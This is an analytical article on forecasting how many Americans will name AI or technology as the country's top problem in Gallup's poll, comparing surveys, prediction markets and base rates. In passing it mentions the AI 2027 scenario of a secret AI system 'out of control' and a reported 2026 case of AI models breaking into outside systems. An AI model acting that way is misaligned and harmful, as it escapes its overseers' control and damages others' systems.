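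In the last survey question, respondents forecast what percentage of Americans would give answers that Gallup classifies as "advancement of computers/technology". They saw Gallup's results since March 2024, which were around 0.5% or below. Under the settlement rule in *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a matching question on the play-money betting site Manifold, the correct answer would be the average of Gallup's four latest monthly results as of December 31, 2025. Averaging reduces the effect of short spikes. If the result had been 8% in one month and 0.5% in the other three, the average would have been about 2.4%.

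The median forecast was 2%, more than four times the level at the time. The result was about 0.625%.

Some respondents forecast more than 5%, expecting attention to spike as AI affected the job market and concern about its safety grew. Neither caused anything close to a spike in Gallup's 2025 figures. Epoch AI suspects that many of the others expected attention to grow but stay small, so they picked a round number, such as 1% or 2%, without thinking hard about the exact figure.

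Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual result. Of the 111 usable ranges, 73% did contain it, so most of these respondents had considered a figure below 1% plausible. This share doesn't show whether the group was well calibrated, because everyone was forecasting the same number and a single surprise would have made nearly all of them wrong.

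By contrast, the same group underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey materials gave an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

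These forecasters overestimated how quickly progress in AI would change the public's priorities, but they did not overestimate AI in general. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. AI companies' sales grew far more than they expected, while the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem grew far less. People and businesses can pay for AI without thinking of it as a national problem, so revenue is a poor guide to how many people will name AI as the top problem.

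### How the forecasts for 2025 scored

A forecast is useful only if it beats a simple alternative, usually a no-change forecast, which assumes the next value will equal the last one. The table compares several forecasts with the result of 0.625%.

| Forecast | Share naming technology (%) | Miss in points | Miss as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | 2 | +1.38 | 3.2 times too high |
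| Metaculus, February 2025 | 1.44 | +0.82 | 2.3 times too high |
| Metaculus, student group's version, February 2025 | 1.24 | +0.62 | 2.0 times too high |
| Metaculus, latest estimate | 1.15 | +0.53 | 1.8 times too high |
| Manifold, December 2024, median | just over 1 | about +0.4 | 1.7 times too high |
| No change from March–December 2024 | 0.45 | −0.18 | 1.4 times too low |
| No change from September–December 2024 | 0.38 | −0.25 | 1.6 times too low |

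Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single estimate. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* (2024) had only six forecasters in February 2025. Their combined forecast gave a 75% chance that the result would be above 0.81%, but the result was lower. The estimate later fell to 1.15%, which was still too high. Ten people forecast on Metaculus' version of the question for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, which was open for eight days in February 2025.

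The no-change forecasts, at 0.38%, came closest to the four-month average, but their lead is less clear against December's figure alone, which was 1%. They missed that figure by 0.62 percentage points, while a forecast of 2% missed it by 1 point. By ratio, the 2% forecast was closer, because it was double the December figure, which was 2.6 times the no-change forecast.

Even allowing for Gallup's rounding, the four-month average was at most about 0.75%, so every forecast that predicted a clear rise was too high.

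### Forecasts still open

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra placed third in the AI Digest survey. She later judged her forecast for public attention somewhat too high and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion much too low. For December 2026, she expects 2% of Americans to name technology as the top problem, with a 20th percentile of 1% and an 80th percentile of 7%.

Gallup's figures through September 2026 don't yet show the rise Cotra expected. Technology was at 1% in September and lower in most of the earlier months. Her forecast gives at most a 20% chance of a result below 1%. For Gallup to report 2%, about 15 people in 1,000 would have to name technology. If the true share is still around 0.75%, chance alone would produce that many only about once in a hundred months, so her median requires a real increase.

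Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much larger shift by January 2028. The question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) opened in June 2025, and the estimate was 19.3% that August. By July 2026 it was 11.7%. Some of the drop may be due to a change in who was forecasting, since the number of forecasters listed fell from 136 to 96.

Even the lower estimate is bold, because it would put AI level with inflation, the economy in general and immigration within about 16 months. Each of those issues drew between 10% and 13% in September 2026. Metaculus users who argued for a lower figure pointed out that the public is focused on the economy, immigration and the government, that technology had stayed below half a percent despite three years of developments in AI, and that even major issues get fairly low shares.

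In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He acknowledges that AI does not appear on Gallup's list, but argues that it is already unpopular and that its disruptive effects are coming sooner than most people think. To top Gallup's list, AI would have to overtake the government, which between 25% and 32% of respondents named in the year to September 2026. But McGuire doesn't tie his prediction to a poll, and an issue can dominate a campaign without topping that list.

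Several betting questions on Manifold require less public concern about AI than they seem to. In February 2026, bettors gave a 66% chance that AI would be among voters' top five issues before the 2028 election. That question ranks issues by how many people call them extremely or very important, so respondents can count toward AI's total without ranking it above any other issue. In May, bettors gave a 60% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion on Gallup's open question in 2028. Abortion and technology were already tied at 1% in August and September 2026.

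### No change and trend

In the twelve months to September 2026, Gallup reported 1% for the technology category four times and less than 0.5% eight times. If nothing changes, the most likely result in any month is less than 0.5%, with about a one in three chance of 1%. A year of results is a better basis for this kind of forecast than the latest month, because single months are so noisy.

A trend forecast assumes that recent growth will continue. The average rose by about 0.25 percentage points between late 2024 and late 2025. It would reach 1.1% at the end of 2027 if it kept rising by that amount each year, or 1.7% if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Both figures may be too high, because the rise they are based on could be due to chance. To reach the Metaculus estimate of 11.7%, the share would have to double about every four months from its level in the summer of 2026.

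Gallup's monthly data on economic problems, which go back to 2001, are enough to test the two methods. Suppose that each December a forecaster had predicted the next December's share, once by assuming no change and once by repeating the past year's change. Over the 20 years for which Gallup's data allow both forecasts, the no-change forecast would have missed by an average of 10.4 points and the trend forecast by 14.1.

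In a typical year the two methods did about equally well. Extending the trend did badly when the trend reversed, especially after the financial crisis. Mentions of economic problems rose from 31% in December 2007 to 77% a year later, so the trend forecast for December 2009 would have been an impossible 123%. The actual figure was 55%.

But a forecast of no change cannot predict a jump. Its largest error, 46 points, came in 2008, when a good forecast would have been most valuable.

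### How quickly other issues have risen and fallen

A forecaster who thinks AI could suddenly become a leading issue can check how often other issues have done so. The table gives some of the larger and smaller rises in Gallup's record, including figures from its April and May 2026 surveys.

| Problem | Rise | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic problems, 2007–2009 | 22% to 86% | 16 months | 51% eight months later, then 76% in 2011 |
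| Economic problems, 2021–2022 | 9% to 46% | 21 months | 29% six months later |
| Immigration, 2026 | 10% to 20% | 1 month | 11% two months later |
| War in the Middle East, 2026 | under 0.5% to 8% | 2 months | 3% three months later, then 7% |
| Police brutality, 2025 | 1% to 3% | 1 month | Under 0.5% two months later |

The two largest rises took more than a year, and they involved prices, jobs and savings, which people notice without reading the news. The economy also started from a higher level than AI. The share of respondents naming an economic problem has not fallen below 9% in the past 25 years. The war is a closer parallel for AI, because almost no one named it at first and few Americans experienced it directly. The share naming it peaked at 8%, even though the United States was one of the countries fighting.

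The September 11 attacks caused a much bigger shift. The share of respondents naming an economic problem fell from 39% in the survey that began on September 7, 2001, to 20% in October, then recovered to 30% in December and 40% the following February. The attacks therefore crowded out economic worries for about five months, although the weak economy may have contributed to the recovery. After the November 2015 attacks in Paris, economic mentions similarly fell from 39% to 21% in a month and were back at 39% by February. No more than 1% of respondents named terrorism in any month from March to September 2026.

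Covid-19 took longer to fade as a concern. Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* lets people choose three issues from a list. The share choosing Covid-19 fell from 52% in 2022 to 20%, then about 6%, then 3% in 2026. These figures are higher than an open question would produce, because people chose from a list, but the decline is clear. In Gallup's surveys from May to September 2026, less than 0.5% named any disease or virus.

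The pandemic also had surprisingly little effect on the share of Americans who named an economic issue as the top problem. That share was 13% in both March and April 2020, when businesses were closing across the country, then reached 19% in late May and fell to 9% in July. People were presumably naming the virus instead of the unemployment it caused. If layoffs were ever as clearly tied to AI, many of those affected might name AI instead of jobs. But employers cut jobs for many reasons, and AI's role is usually harder to see than a lockdown's.

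Climate change shows that an issue can stay familiar for years without becoming a top problem. Around 27% of Research!America's respondents chose it for several years, but only 14.5% did in 2026. New options on the list, such as "growing social and political divides", which drew 20.9%, may explain some of that fall. In Gallup's open question, the environment and climate change together drew 1% or less in every month from March to September 2026. AI could follow the same course, with many people concerned about it but few naming it as the top problem.

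Counting how many of the minor issues at one date later became prominent is a better starting point than looking only at famous jumps, which would make jumps seem more common than they are. In December 2025, about 25 of Gallup's categories stood at 1% or less. By September 2026, only two of them had reached 5% in any month, and both were about war. A single event in one year is far too little to establish a rate, but it suggests that a minor issue has less than one chance in ten of a jump that size within a year. Forecasters can reasonably give AI a higher chance, since it is changing faster than most of the others, but a median forecast of 11.7% implies a chance above half, which would need a strong argument.

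### News coverage and events as predictors

A forecaster can use news coverage by estimating how the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem has changed with the number of AI stories, then predicting future coverage and converting it into a share. The past relationship gives little reason to expect a rise. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage on 18 news sites grew 6.4-fold after ChatGPT's release, which is about 2.7 doublings. The technology share rose by half a point at most, or less than 0.2 points per doubling. At that rate, raising the share from 0.75% to 2% would take about a hundred times as much coverage.

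Such a model could still miss a change in what the stories are about. A thousand articles about layoffs might have more effect than ten thousand about new products. The model would also need a forecast of news coverage, which is hard to predict because much of it depends on unexpected events. The method is more promising over a few weeks, because anyone can count this month's stories immediately, while Gallup has to finish its interviews before it can publish.

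For the longer term, it may be better to forecast the events themselves:

1. Define an event precisely enough that people will agree on whether it has happened.
2. Estimate the chance that it will happen before the forecast date.
3. Estimate how many people would name AI at the peak of the reaction.
4. Estimate how long the reaction would last.
5. Combine the result with a forecast for the case where the event does not happen.

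*AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Eli Lifland, who also worked on the AI Digest survey, gives a figure of 20% for the third step, the share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem. In its October 2027 chapter, public concern reaches that level after a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that a leading company's secret AI system is out of control. The newspaper also reports that the system could help make biological weapons and automate most white-collar jobs. By then, AI is already doing a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024.

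The 20% for October 2027 is a guess about what would follow from the scenario's particular series of events, not a forecast that holds regardless of them. It is plausible beside Gallup's record, at about the level immigration reached in February 2026 and more than twice the peak for the Middle East war. But a milder version of the leak has happened in real life. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem stayed at 1% in August and September. News that an AI system has behaved dangerously is evidently not enough by itself to raise that share. In the scenario, the public is also losing work to AI and already distrusts it.

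The AI Digest respondents who forecast more than 5% had events of this kind in mind. They may have been right about how a jobs crisis would affect public opinion, but they were wrong to treat one as likely within a year, or to expect it to affect the poll that quickly.

### A worked forecast

Suppose someone wants to forecast the share Gallup will report for one month in late 2027. They think there is a 20% chance each year of an event that would make 20% of Americans name AI, as in *AI 2027*, and that the reaction would last three months. The chance that any given month falls within such a reaction is

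0.20 × 3/12 = 0.05

or 5%. They also give a 15% chance to slow growth that has brought AI to 3%, which leaves an 80% chance that the share is still about 0.7%. These probabilities are only illustrative.

| Outcome | Chance | Share naming AI (%) | Chance × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 80% | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Slow growth | 15% | 3 | 0.45 |
| Reaction to a major event | 5% | 20 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | 2.01 |

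The median is 0.7%, because there is an 80% chance of that outcome. The mean is almost three times as high, and half of it comes from an event with a 5% chance. Someone who holds these beliefs could reasonably answer either "0.7%" or "2%" when asked what they expect.

Which forecast scores better depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the size of the miss, the median is best. Under the beliefs in the table, a forecast of 0.7% would miss by 1.3 points on average, and a forecast of 2% would miss by 2.1 points. If the penalty is the square of the miss, large errors count much more, and the mean is best.

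This may explain part of the AI Digest result. The median response of 2% happens to equal the mean in this example. If many respondents were averaging over a small chance of a crisis, they could have given that answer while thinking a result below 1% was most likely. The ranges they gave are consistent with this but don't prove it. People who picked a round number would have given the same answer.

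Manifold's odds from December 2024 implied a mean forecast far above the median. The odds were 49% that the average share of Americans calling AI the top problem would be 1% or less, and 8% that it would be above 10%, so the median was just over 1%. The mean was about 2.6%, if we take the midpoint of each range and count everything above 10% as exactly 10%.

Odds for extreme results can also be unreliable. In mid-December 2025, Manifold's odds were 22% that technology would reach 1% in Gallup's poll before the end of the year, 12% that it would reach 2% and 11% that it would reach 5%. Taken literally, these odds mean that if technology reached 2%, it would almost certainly reach 5% too. With about two weeks left in the year, it is more likely that few people were betting on the less probable outcomes.

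How long a reaction lasts matters as much as how likely the event is. If the reaction in the example lasted a full year instead of three months, the chance of finding AI at 20% in a given month would rise from 5% to 20%. Taking the extra 15 points from the "little change" row would raise the mean to 4.9%, but the median would stay at 0.7%. To get a median near the Metaculus estimate for January 2028, a forecaster has to believe that a large rise is more likely than not and that it will last until that month.

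### Whether the Gallup share is a good target

Gallup's question suits forecasting because its wording stays the same and its results are public, so forecasters rarely have to argue about who was right. The question is also open-ended, so an organization that wants AI to look important can't raise AI's share of responses by adding it to a list of choices.

The drawback is that the figure hardly moves at the bottom of the scale. Americans' views on AI could change a great deal while Gallup still reports an asterisk or 1%. Forecasters who simply predicted "1% or less" every month since 2024 would have had an excellent record without understanding public opinion any better than other forecasters.

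Cotra calls the share "a bit of an awkward metric" and would prefer to forecast AI's median rank among issues. A pollster would ask each respondent to rank a list of issues by importance, then take the middle of the positions AI received. If AI moved from twelfth to eighth on most people's lists, its median rank would improve, but its share in Gallup's question might not change. If 5% of respondents came to put AI first and everyone else ignored it, Gallup's figure would jump and the median rank would stay almost the same.

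A median rank would also have problems. It would depend on how the pollster divided up the issues, since AI could rank lower if inflation, jobs and taxes were listed separately than if they were grouped as "the economy". Most people also can't say confidently whether an issue ranks ninth or eleventh. Cotra is not aware of any regular poll that asks for such a ranking, so forecasters would have no past results to start from.

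The order of the categories in Gallup's table is no substitute, because a few responses can move a category many places. In September 2026, technology tied with 15 other categories for 19th place. If slightly fewer respondents had mentioned it, Gallup would have printed an asterisk instead of a percentage, and technology would have ranked below all 15.

Forecasters could get more from Gallup's question by adding up the number of people each percentage represents, which Gallup published for July 2026, over a full year of surveys. With about 12,000 interviews, a rise from 0.5% to 1% would mean roughly 120 people instead of 60, far too large a difference to be due to chance. However, a yearly total would be slow to show a sudden change. Mentions of AI may rise gradually or all at once, so it makes sense to forecast both the yearly total and the chance that AI reaches some higher level, such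 as 5%, in any single month.
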